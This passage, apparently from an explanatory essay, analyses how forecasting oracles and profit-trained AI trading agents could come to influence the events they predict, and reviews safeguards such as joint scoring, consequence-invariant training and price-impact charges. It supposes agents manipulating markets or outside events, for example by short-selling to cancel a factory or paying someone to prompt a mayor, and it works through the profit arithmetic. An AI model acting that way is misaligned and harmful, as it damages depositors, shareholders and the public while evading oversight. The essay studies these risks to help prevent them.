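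A trading firm could have a model predict the results of each order it might place, and have a fixed rule choose which order to place. The predictions themselves wouldn't affect the market, because nobody outside the firm would see them. But suppose the model correctly predicts that buying 3,500 contracts will alarm depositors and make the contracts worth more. A rule that picks the order with the highest predicted profit will then choose that purchase. The system as a whole still has an incentive to influence the run, even though the model doesn't. Paying the model a share of the firm's profit, as Oesterheld and Conitzer's proposal would suggest, doesn't help, because that profit leaves out the harm to depositors.

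### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's joint scoring rules remove the need for the decision-maker to choose at random. At least two forecasters give outcome probabilities for every option, and each earns her score under a proper scoring rule minus the average of the others' scores. If the decision-maker chooses an option that is easier to predict, all the scores rise and the gain cancels.

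In the main version, the decision-maker takes the most favorable forecast for each option and picks the option with the best one. Suppose two forecasters both give the loan a chance of 0.20 and the merger 0.25. The regulator picks the merger and both earn zero. If either forecaster raised her forecast for the loan to 0.50, the regulator would choose the loan. That forecaster's expected score would be −0.25 and her rival's −0.34, so she would gain 0.09 at her rival's expense, which means the misleading forecasts are not an equilibrium.

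Hudson proves that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the truly best option and all the forecasts for it are honest. The forecasts for other options may still be somewhat wrong. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat options, outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of zero-sum rule works, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

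Hudson illustrates the difference with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. A certain type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A single forecaster scored on accuracy would announce exactly 70%, because that is the closest she can get to the resulting 90% without triggering the extra care. If the hospital asked for conditional forecasts, she would report 90% without the care and falsely report an even higher risk with it. Under joint scoring, a rival could win by reporting the true 20%, which would lead the hospital to provide the care.

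These theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose the loan's true chance is 0.22 and the merger's is 0.25. One forecaster knows both numbers, while her rival knows the merger's but thinks the loan's is 0.10. She can outscore him only if the regulator chooses the loan, so she reports 0.26 for it, and the regulator chooses it even though the merger is the better plan. Her exaggeration lowers her expected score by 0.0016 and his error lowers his by 0.0144, so she expects to beat him by 0.0128.

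Hudson acknowledges that a theory without this assumption is needed, but worries less about the problem when both forecasts come from the same model. The experiments partly tested this in an artificial environment with eight options, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialized neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favored options with better forecasts. To give the model an incentive to manipulate, each training update took into account how the forecast affected the decision.

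Without joint scoring, the model became very accurate about the options the decision-maker chose, but its accuracy across all eight options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's benefit stopped improving. With joint scoring, accuracy and benefit both kept rising. This happened both when the model competed against an exact copy of itself and when Hudson switched off random parts of the network to give the two competitors slightly different forecasts.

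Another experiment began with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between slightly different versions of the model removed more of this behavior than leaving the forecast's effect on the decision out of the updates. Competition against an exact copy worked about as well as leaving the effect out, and the two methods produced nearly identical updates. A developer who controls every update could therefore get much of the benefit without a second forecaster. Joint scoring should matter more when influence is rewarded in some other way, such as by selection among finished models.

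A trading firm could imitate joint scoring by paying each agent its own profit minus the average profit of the others. If two agents each hold 1,000 contracts on a bank run, a run raises their profits equally and changes neither agent's pay. But if one holds 3,000 and the other 1,000, the first still has a relative position of 2,000 contracts and gains from a run. Forecasters who know the same probabilities report the same numbers, which leaves them with no relative position, but traders with the same beliefs may hold different amounts because they have different budgets or bought at different prices. Making payments add up to zero doesn't remove the incentive by itself, because any event contract is already zero-sum between buyer and seller, and the buyer still gains if she can cause the event.

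### Training that ignores the consequences of answers

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) puts the safeguard in the training process. It proposes a system, Scientist AI, containing a predictor that learns from a fixed set of records. The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from some prior assumptions and those records.

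Requirement 3.36 of the proposal forbids any signal that rewards or selects a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. It applies to the training objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions, and it covers predicted and desired consequences as well as real ones. Training that meets it is consequence-invariant in the ordinary sense. The requirement rules out policy gradient on live scores and selection by live loss, the two procedures that led the newspaper's model to announce 0.675. If the developers later observe an answer's effects, they may add them to the records for a new training run, as with any other event.

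The predictor can still learn that forecasts affect events. It has to answer questions such as how likely a run would be if the newspaper announced 0.60, so in effect it estimates the reaction function. A separate outer program decides what to announce. Definition 3.41 states the consistency condition that the announced number q should meet:

q = Q(run, if the newspaper announces q),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. The estimate treats the announcement as an action that someone takes, not as evidence about the bank. If the estimates are accurate, q is a fixed point, which in the bank example is 0.60. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a price forecast that is still right after the market has moved in response to it.

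If several numbers meet the condition, the outer program must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. With fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, it could announce 0.1 because that leads to the fewest runs. If no number qualifies, it can announce one that comes close. The program also withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of a specified harm by at least a set threshold. If the harm is a run and the threshold is 0.3, the newspaper would print nothing, because publishing 0.60 raises the probability of a run from 0.50 to 0.60, and the log odds by 0.41.

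Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior favors no future over another that the prior treats as equivalent. They also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Before training, R is the largest share of predictors at any one level of loss that would be dangerous if deployed. Training can multiply that share by at most C. If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a thousand. If C is a million, the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

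The theorem assumes that a finite C exists, and the proof is then a few lines of algebra. Bengio and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that C and R are small. They focus on harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. Such patterns of error should be rare among untrained predictors, and nothing in training favors them. The argument may not apply to a bank run, since a single widely read forecast could cause one.

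They also offer a formal version of consequence-invariance and show its limits with a marker that moves left or right along a line, with forecasts influencing each step. The formal condition prevents a predictor from steering the marker from both sides toward a point five steps to the right, because the predictor would have to pull equally toward the mirror-image point on the left. But the predictor could still steer the marker toward the center, which is its own mirror image. How this condition relates to Requirement 3.36 remains partly open.

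Bengio and colleagues report no full implementation. Before training, the system would have to convert ordinary text into records that distinguish established facts from claims someone made. They list requirements for this step but give no finished algorithm, and they leave the main empirical tests to future work.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a capable system trained to reduce its prediction error would not learn to make the world more predictable, because the training records are fixed and changing the world can't reduce the training loss. The argument is convincing for a single training run, but the same separation is harder to ensure across successive models. Even if the developer never selects models by their error on live forecasts, customers may do so, as when a newspaper cancels its subscription to a predictor because the published forecasts scored badly.

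For trading, the nearest equivalent is a market model that learns only from records and a separate program that places the orders. The firm would choose among versions of the model by how well they fit the records, never by how much money they had made. This would be hard for a trading firm to accept, because live profit is its most direct evidence that a strategy works. The ordering program would also need a rule that excludes gains from influence, such as valuing each contract at the probability the event would have if the firm placed no order.

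### Reporting a set of probabilities

Bengio and colleagues let people decide which self-consistent answer the outer program should prioritize. Heitzig proposes a rule that determines the set of probabilities the oracle reports, without requiring anyone to say which future is better.

Someone who hears a range of probabilities may act on only part of it. Let f(C) be the probability of the event after people act on the set C. Heitzig calls C strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that can result when people adopt some subset of it:

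C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The oracle must report the smallest such set. The procedure for finding it starts with the empty set, which stands for giving no answer, and records the resulting probability. It then adds to the collection the probabilities that would result from announcing each subset of the numbers collected so far, and repeats. Enlarging the collection never removes a possible reaction, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest solution. Sometimes the process continues forever, and the values it approaches must also be added to the collection.

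In the startup example, if the oracle announced 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the startup's chance of success would equal the number announced. Heitzig assumes that the chance is 0.40 if the oracle makes no forecast. If investors hear 0.40, it falls to 0.31, and if they hear 0.31, it falls to 0.23. Repeating this leads toward 0.1. The smallest strongly self-consistent set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with some isolated points between 0.26 and 0.40. It contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because optimism sustains itself only when the forecast is above 0.8.

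A set with isolated points is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers a version that allows only intervals. The result is simple if the reaction is continuous, higher forecasts never make the event less likely, and people who hear a range react no more extremely than they would to some number within it. The interval then runs from the event's probability when no forecast is given to the fixed point reached from there by repeated updating. It would be 50% to 60% for the newspaper's bank and a single number for a comet. Investors in Heitzig's example don't meet the last condition, because uncertainty itself pulls the startup's chances back toward 40%. If they met it, the founder would hear 10% to 40%.

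Heitzig's rule always gives an answer and leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but the founder's future still depends on what the oracle reports. Investors who hear 10% to 40% may abandon a company that would have had a 90% chance if the oracle had announced 90%. Heitzig replies that someone who starts from the no-answer probability and updates honestly would never reach 90%. He also describes a variant that includes every self-consistent number, which here gives 10% to 90%. Investors might well respond differently to that range, so whoever picks the variant also affects the company's prospects. Using a fixed rule still seems preferable to letting the oracle pick, because people can inspect the rule before anyone asks about a particular company.

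The method also needs an estimate of how people would react to every possible set, although they hear only one. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. No outcome can test the estimates for the other sets, just as none can test an estimate for a rescue plan that the regulator never chooses.

A trading agent can't place a set of orders that way, but it could use the interval to decide when to trade. In the newspaper's market, the run has probability 0.57 if the agent leaves the price at 50 cents, and the fixed point is 0.60. The agent could buy only when the price is below 57 cents and sell only when it is above 60 cents. Starting from 50 cents, it would stop buying at 57 cents and make $78.40 on average, compared with $100 if it stopped at 60 cents and $122.50 if it stopped at 67.5 cents.

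### Learning to manage price impact

An agent loses more by not learning how its own orders move the price than by forgoing some profit. Suppose a contract trades at 50 cents and is worth 60, and every 1,000 contracts the agent buys raise the price by 1 cent. The agent makes the most profit, 500 dollars, by buying 10,000 contracts at an average of 55 cents. But if its training rewards are calculated from prices that its orders can't affect, it appears to make 10 cents on every contract, however many it buys, so it learns to buy as many as the firm allows. If the limit is 30,000, it pays an average of 65 cents in the real market and loses 1,500 dollars.

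A firm may place orders that are much too large if it doesn't account for their effect on the price. This problem arises with recorded prices, held-back orders and any rule that calculates profit as though the firm hadn't traded. An oracle that doesn't account for the effects of its answer is less accurate, but the answer takes no more resources to produce.

The firm could subtract a charge for price impact from the agent's reward. It would base the charge on an estimate of how much an order of each size raises the price the agent pays, and would still value the contracts as if the agent couldn't affect the event. With an accurate charge, the agent in the example would buy 10,000 contracts and gain nothing by making the event more likely. The firm would also have to value the contracts the agent already holds at prices from before the agent's latest order. Otherwise, an agent that held 20,000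 contracts could add 200 dollars to its reward by buying another 1,000 and raising the price by a cent.

Estimating the charge requires placing real orders, because records of other people's trades don't show how the market would respond to the agent's own. Even then, the estimates may be too inaccurate to trade on, as they were with 500 orders in Tsaknaki and colleagues' simulated market.

An agent with a good estimate of how far 1,000 contracts move the price can split a large purchase into smaller ones to keep its costs down. It can use the same estimate to work out how much it would have to buy to push a settlement price over a threshold. The firm can leave the profit from such a push out of the agent's reward, but withholding the estimate would make the agent worse at ordinary trading.

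## Whether profit-maximizing trading agents acquire reasons to influence outside events

A firm that trains an agent on live profit without any of these safeguards may end up rewarding it for changing the events it bets on. The argument that this will happen has five premises.

1. The agent's profit depends on an outside event.
2. Some action open to the agent changes the probability of that event.
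3. Training or selection credits the agent with profit it gains that way.
4. The agent can find the action.
5. The gain exceeds the cost, including any penalties.

If all five hold, agents earn more when they act this way, so training or selection will reinforce the behavior. This doesn't imply that an agent wants the event to happen or plans to cause it.

As for any trader, the gain is the agent's position N times the change Δ in probability that the action causes. If the action costs c and carries a chance π of a penalty F, it pays when

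NΔ > c + πF.

### Having a stake

Many trading programs are designed to avoid a stake in the outcome. A market maker earns the gap between its buying and selling prices, and aims to buy about as many contracts as it sells. If purchases and sales balance, its net position in contracts on a bank run is zero, and it gains nothing by causing a run.

Agents that bet on their own forecasts deliberately take a financial stake in the outcome. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Raven-Agent, which trades on Polymarket using a language model's probabilities. Its formula stakes a quarter of the Kelly bet, the amount that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run if the forecast is right. With 10,000 dollars, a price of 60 cents and a forecast of 0.70, the stake is 625 dollars, enough for about 1,042 contracts. Raising the event's probability by ten percentage points would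 then be worth about 104 dollars to the agent, which wouldn't pay for much interference.

Traders can hold many more contracts when each one is cheap. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave each of six language models 10,000 dollars to trade on Kalshi, an American exchange for event contracts. No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market. This limit caps what an agent can lose on an event, but not what it can gain by changing the event. With 1,500 dollars, an agent could buy 30,000 contracts at 5 cents, if enough people were willing to sell, and a ten-cent rise in the price would then earn it 3,000 dollars.

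### The agent that can only place orders

The argument is hardest to make for an agent that can only place orders, because it can directly change only prices. That is enough to decide some contracts. For example, late bitcoin purchases could decide Polymarket's five-minute contract because it settled on the price of bitcoin. But a price can lead to a bank run or a factory closure only if someone outside the market sees the price and acts on it.

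Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012), in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, give three reasons why people might act on market prices. Managers, lenders and regulators may learn from a price, since it combines what many traders know. Some contracts depend on prices, as when a company ties its managers' pay to its share price. And some people may follow prices irrationally, though Bond and colleagues suspect that even they do so because prices usually contain information. A manipulator can exploit this reliance on prices by trading as though she had information.

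*Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) shows how such a trader can profit. Suppose a company with a million shares is deciding whether to build a factory. The factory will add 30 dollars to the value of each share if demand is high and subtract 10 if demand is low, and both are equally likely. On average it adds 10 dollars per share, so the managers will build it unless they learn something discouraging. For simplicity, suppose the shares are worth nothing without the factory.

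A speculator learns the level of demand with probability 0.8 and otherwise learns nothing. In each of two trading rounds, she can buy 10,000 shares, sell 10,000 or stay out, and a second trader picks one of these options at random. A market maker sees only the total of their orders and sets the price equal to the expected value of a share. The managers see the same total.

The speculator buys if she knows demand is high and sells if she knows it is low. Suppose she has learned nothing and sells anyway. She sells short, which means that she borrows the shares and has to buy them back later. If the total reveals that she sold, the managers think it twice as likely that she has bad news as that she has none. They then value the factory at

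(2/3)(−10) + (1/3)(10) = −3.33 dollars per share,

and cancel it. If the random trader happens to buy in the same round, the two orders add up to zero and hide her sale.

| What the orders reveal | Probability | Price of her first 10,000 shares | Price of her second 10,000 shares | Factory | Her total gain, per share of one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her first sale | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | Canceled | 0 |
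| Only her second sale | 2/9 | 11.33 | 0 | Canceled | 11.33 |
| Neither sale | 1/9 | 11.33 | 10 | Built | 1.33 |

She gains 2.67 dollars per share on average, or about 26,700 dollars. If she skipped the first round, she could still sell in the second whenever a random purchase had pushed the price too high, but she would earn only 2.22 dollars per share.

Most of the 2.67 dollars comes from the cancellation. After her first sale, she is short 10,000 shares. Her second sale makes the managers more likely to cancel a factory that is worth building on average, which adds 2.22 dollars per share to her expected profit. The other 0.44 comes from the first price of 11.33 dollars, which includes the value of the chance that the managers will learn of low demand from later trading. She knows that they can't learn this from her own trades.

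Shareholders lose far more than she gains. Compared with staying out of the first round, her strategy lowers the expected value of each share by $2.22, or about $2.2 million across the whole company.

### When the short seller's plan fails

The plan fails if managers give less weight to the price. With these payoffs, they cancel the factory only if the speculator is informed more than two thirds of the time. If she were informed half the time, the factory would still be worth 3.33 dollars per share on average after a visible sale, so managers would build it. An uninformed speculator would then have sold shares for 3.33 dollars that she expects to be worth 10. Managers who already know the level of demand wouldn't react to the price, and Goldstein and Guembel prove that an uninformed speculator would then never trade in the first round.

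A company could also commit to building unless the selling was very heavy, for example by paying its managers a bonus for investing. It would then build some bad factories, so it would have to weigh those losses against the gain from discouraging manipulation. Better-informed managers may not always solve the problem either. In an earlier paper, *Manipulation, the allocational role of prices and production externalities*, Goldstein and Gümbel study companies whose investments benefit one another. Managers of these companies may ignore their own information, even when it is perfect, and follow the share price.

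Competition from other uninformed traders doesn't remove the speculator's profit. They can't safely copy her, because they would sometimes sell when she had good news and was buying. An AI agent that never has useful information faces the same obstacle. An agent can profit this way only if other people think it probably has useful information and it can tell when it has none.

A large shareholder has more reason to resist, since she loses if the managers cancel a good factory. Bond and colleagues cite a 2012 model by Khanna and Mathews in which such a shareholder can counter the manipulator. Informed buyers may resist too. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2015) found that when managers learn from prices, informed buying becomes more profitable and informed selling less so. A seller with accurate bad news warns the managers off a bad investment, which raises the company's value and reduces her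 profit. A buyer with good news helps them make a good investment and shares in the benefit.

In Goldstein and Guembel's model, an uninformed trader can profit from manipulating a company's decision only by selling its shares. Buying might persuade the managers to build a bad factory, but this would lower the value of the buyer's own shares. That loss is a weaker deterrent if people can also trade contracts on the decision. Someone with contracts that pay if the company builds could lose money on the shares and still profit overall, much as a trader could accept a loss on bitcoin to win a bet on its price.

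### How much prices affect decisions

Bond and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether managers learn from prices. A 2005 study by Luo found that companies were more likely to cancel a merger after a poor stock market reaction, especially when investors probably knew something the managers didn't. A 1991 study had found no such pattern. Even a clear pattern wouldn't prove that managers learn from prices, because bad news about a merger could lower the share price and also persuade the managers directly.

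Forced sales offer a better test, because a mutual fund whose investors withdraw money may have to sell shares for reasons unrelated to the companies it owns. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang used such withdrawals in an earlier study and found that the resulting price falls made takeover bids more likely. Orders that contain no news about a company can therefore change what happens to it. A takeover bid usually raises the share price, so it would hurt a short seller but benefit someone who had bet on a takeover.

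Share prices may have only a small effect on investment. *Strategic Information Revelation and Capital Allocation*, which covers American companies from 1990 to 2010, finds that poorly informed managers don't respond more to share prices than well-informed ones do. It concludes that companies learn from prices, but that this has a limited effect on investment. By contrast, VoxChina's *The Real Effects of the Chinese Stock Market* reports that more than 90% of Chinese public companies in a 2019 survey said they watched the stock market closely, both to guide their investments and to obtain outside financing. However, this doesn't show how often prices changed their investment decisions.

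An agent that can only place orders could plausibly influence companies that depend on their share price, but it's harder to see how its orders would change the weather or the result of a football match.

### Agents that can send messages or hire people

An agent that can send messages, publish articles or hire people, as well as trade, could influence an event even if no one misreads a price. Some events are easy to change. For example, the Pew Research Center notes that people on Kalshi and Polymarket can bet on what public figures will say at appearances, though such contracts are a small share of trading.

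Suppose a contract pays if a mayor mentions a stadium at a press conference, and the probability of a mention is 0.10. The price starts at 10 cents, and the market works like the newspaper's. For 500 dollars, an agent can buy about 2,900 contracts, which raises the price to 24 cents. On its own, that purchase loses 210 dollars on average. But if the agent also pays someone 50 dollars to ask the mayor about the stadium, and this raises the probability to 0.40, the agent expects to make about 610 dollars.

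The agent in the stadium example needs 550 dollars and someone willing to ask a question. The short seller in the factory example needed far more capital, as well as a reputation for being well informed. When the random trader hid her first sale, that sale alone was worth about 113,000 dollars.

Few people trade contracts on small events, so nobody can win much on any one contract. An agent could make up for this by influencing the outcomes of hundreds of small events, although each would need its own action and repeated wins might attract attention.

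The agent could also profit by spreading true information. An accurate report on a weak bank could frighten depositors as much as a rumor would, and the agent's contracts that pay out in a bank run would gain just as much value. Rules against spreading false information wouldn't prevent this.

The simplest safeguard is to withhold these actions. Zhang and colleagues let their agents trade, search the web and write notes, and their system rejected attempts to use any other tool. An agent restricted in this way can influence events only through prices.

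### Getting credit for the profit

In most published work on language-model traders, the agents have little chance to be rewarded for influencing events. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) tests agents by replaying historical orders and trades, so nothing an agent does can change the outcome. Wang and colleagues consider large-scale training on live prediction markets infeasible because every exploratory trade spends real money. They surround a language model with fixed rules for choosing trades and limiting risk instead of training a trading policy.

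An agent's behavior can change without further training. The agents in *Prediction Arena* kept notes from one trading session to the next and received a summary of their recent wins and losses. An agent that happened to influence an event and profit from it could write down what it had done and try it again.

People also choose between agents by profit. Zhang and colleagues rank models by account value and describe this as "natural selection pressure" in favor of accurate prediction. They argue that a model can't game this measure. That may be true of the models they tested, which had few ways to affect events. If agents could send messages, the same ranking would reward changing events as much as predicting them. It might even reward manipulation more, since every model in the main group lost money forecasting on Kalshi.

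As with the newspaper's models, selection among a few agents would quickly pick up only actions with large effects.

### Finding the action

Trial and error is a slow way to discover that an action changes an outside event. The agents in *Prediction Arena* made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes for 57 days, or about 2,700 decisions each at one every half hour. An agent that tried an unusual action once in a thousand decisions would have tried it about three times, far too few to learn whether it was profitable. A developer could reduce this problem by pooling the experience of thousands of copies.

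A language model might work out from a contract's rules who or what decides the result and how to affect it. It may not need trial and error to do this, because it has probably read about bank runs, short sellers and people who tampered with sensors. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that advanced trading models might learn that they profit from periods of market stress and then act to make such periods more likely. The Bank wants to monitor this possibility but has not observed it. A model that can describe such a plan might still not carry it out, because its developer may have trained it to refuse.

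### Costs and penalties

If the law punishes manipulation heavily enough, a firm may lose more than it gains. Suppose an action would earn an agent 3,000 dollars, and a regulator would fine the firm 100,000 dollars if it found out. On average, the firm still gains 1,000 dollars if the chance of discovery is 2%, but loses 2,000 dollars if the chance is 5%.

The fine discourages the agent only if it enters the agent's reward. A regulator may take years to impose it, after the agent has finished training, so an agent trained on trading profit learns as if the action were worth the full 3,000 dollars. The firm could subtract an estimated penalty for any action that looked suspicious, but it would have to recognize the action first. The Bank of England notes that manipulation might emerge without the agent's human manager intending it or knowing about it.

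Rules can also bar contracts that would tempt traders to manipulate outcomes. Dai and colleagues point out that American law requires every listed contract to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation," and they argue that contracts on asset prices raise this concern. Supervising agents may be harder. In a Reuters report by Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden says that existing frameworks were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that human approval of every action is unlikely to be realistic.

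### Influence without a reward

Agents can change an event even if none of them gains by doing so. The newspaper's model whose forecast drifted from 0.65 to 0.9 made runs more common, though it was not rewarded for causing them. The same could happen in a market of a thousand small agents if depositors watch the market's forecast and each agent keeps resetting its own forecast to the latest frequency of runs. No single agent could profit much by moving the price, so removing the influence term from every agent's reward would not stop the market's forecast from rising.

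Something similar could happen without retraining. Bond and colleagues describe models in which lenders cut a company's funding when its share price falls. Each sale then weakens the company and gives other traders a reason to sell. The Bank of England worries that AI traders built on the same models or data might take similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis. Each agent could be selling to protect itself from losses, even if it gets no reward for making the crisis worse.

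Traders can profit from influence they did not seek. In a 2006 model by Hirshleifer, Subrahmanyam and Titman, which Bond and colleagues summarize, some investors trade for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects, but their trades affect the company's cash flows and can become profitable as a result. A firm that selected trading programs by their profit in live trading could keep programs that profit this way without knowing why they worked.

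### Rewards for influence that agents never find

An agent may also be rewarded for influence but never discover how to earn that reward. In a short test, it would look exactly like an agent without that reward. The difference might appear only after a change such as a better language model or a new tool. If a firm tested an agent that could only place orders, the firm would learn little about what the agent would do once it could also send messages.

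For this reason, a clean trading record is weaker evidence than a reward that leaves out gains from influence.

### Deployed agents in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no documented case of a deployed AI trading agent changing an outside event in order to profit from a position.

Language-model agents have so far traded on a small scale and mostly without success. Between January 12 and March 9, 2026, the six models in *Prediction Arena* lost between 16% and 31% of their money on Kalshi. They also traded on Polymarket from February 9 and lost an average of 1.1% there. Zhang and colleagues say the agents' positions were too small to influence market prices materially, but they present this as a feature of the design, not something they measured. Raven-Agent had made $53.92 on Polymarket after 20 predictions, too few to show whether it had any skill.

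These agents are poor evidence against the argument. They had little capital and few ways to act, and nobody had trained them at scale on profit from live trading. We would therefore expect them not to influence outside events, even if a better-equipped agent would.

In April 2025, the Bank of England reported that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread use. A year later, Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told a parliamentary committee that financial firms had not adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that posed a risk to the whole system. She expected the risks to grow, possibly quickly. The Bank's financial policy committee had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank was also working on simulations of when trading agents might all sell together and how their objectives could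 take public policy into account.

There might also be cases that nobody has recognized as the work of an AI agent. The owners of the wallets that profited from the late bitcoin orders on Polymarket may have used software, but a program that follows its owner's instructions to push the price hasn't discovered the strategy on its own. The public records don't show whether a person, a simple script or a trained agent made the decisions.
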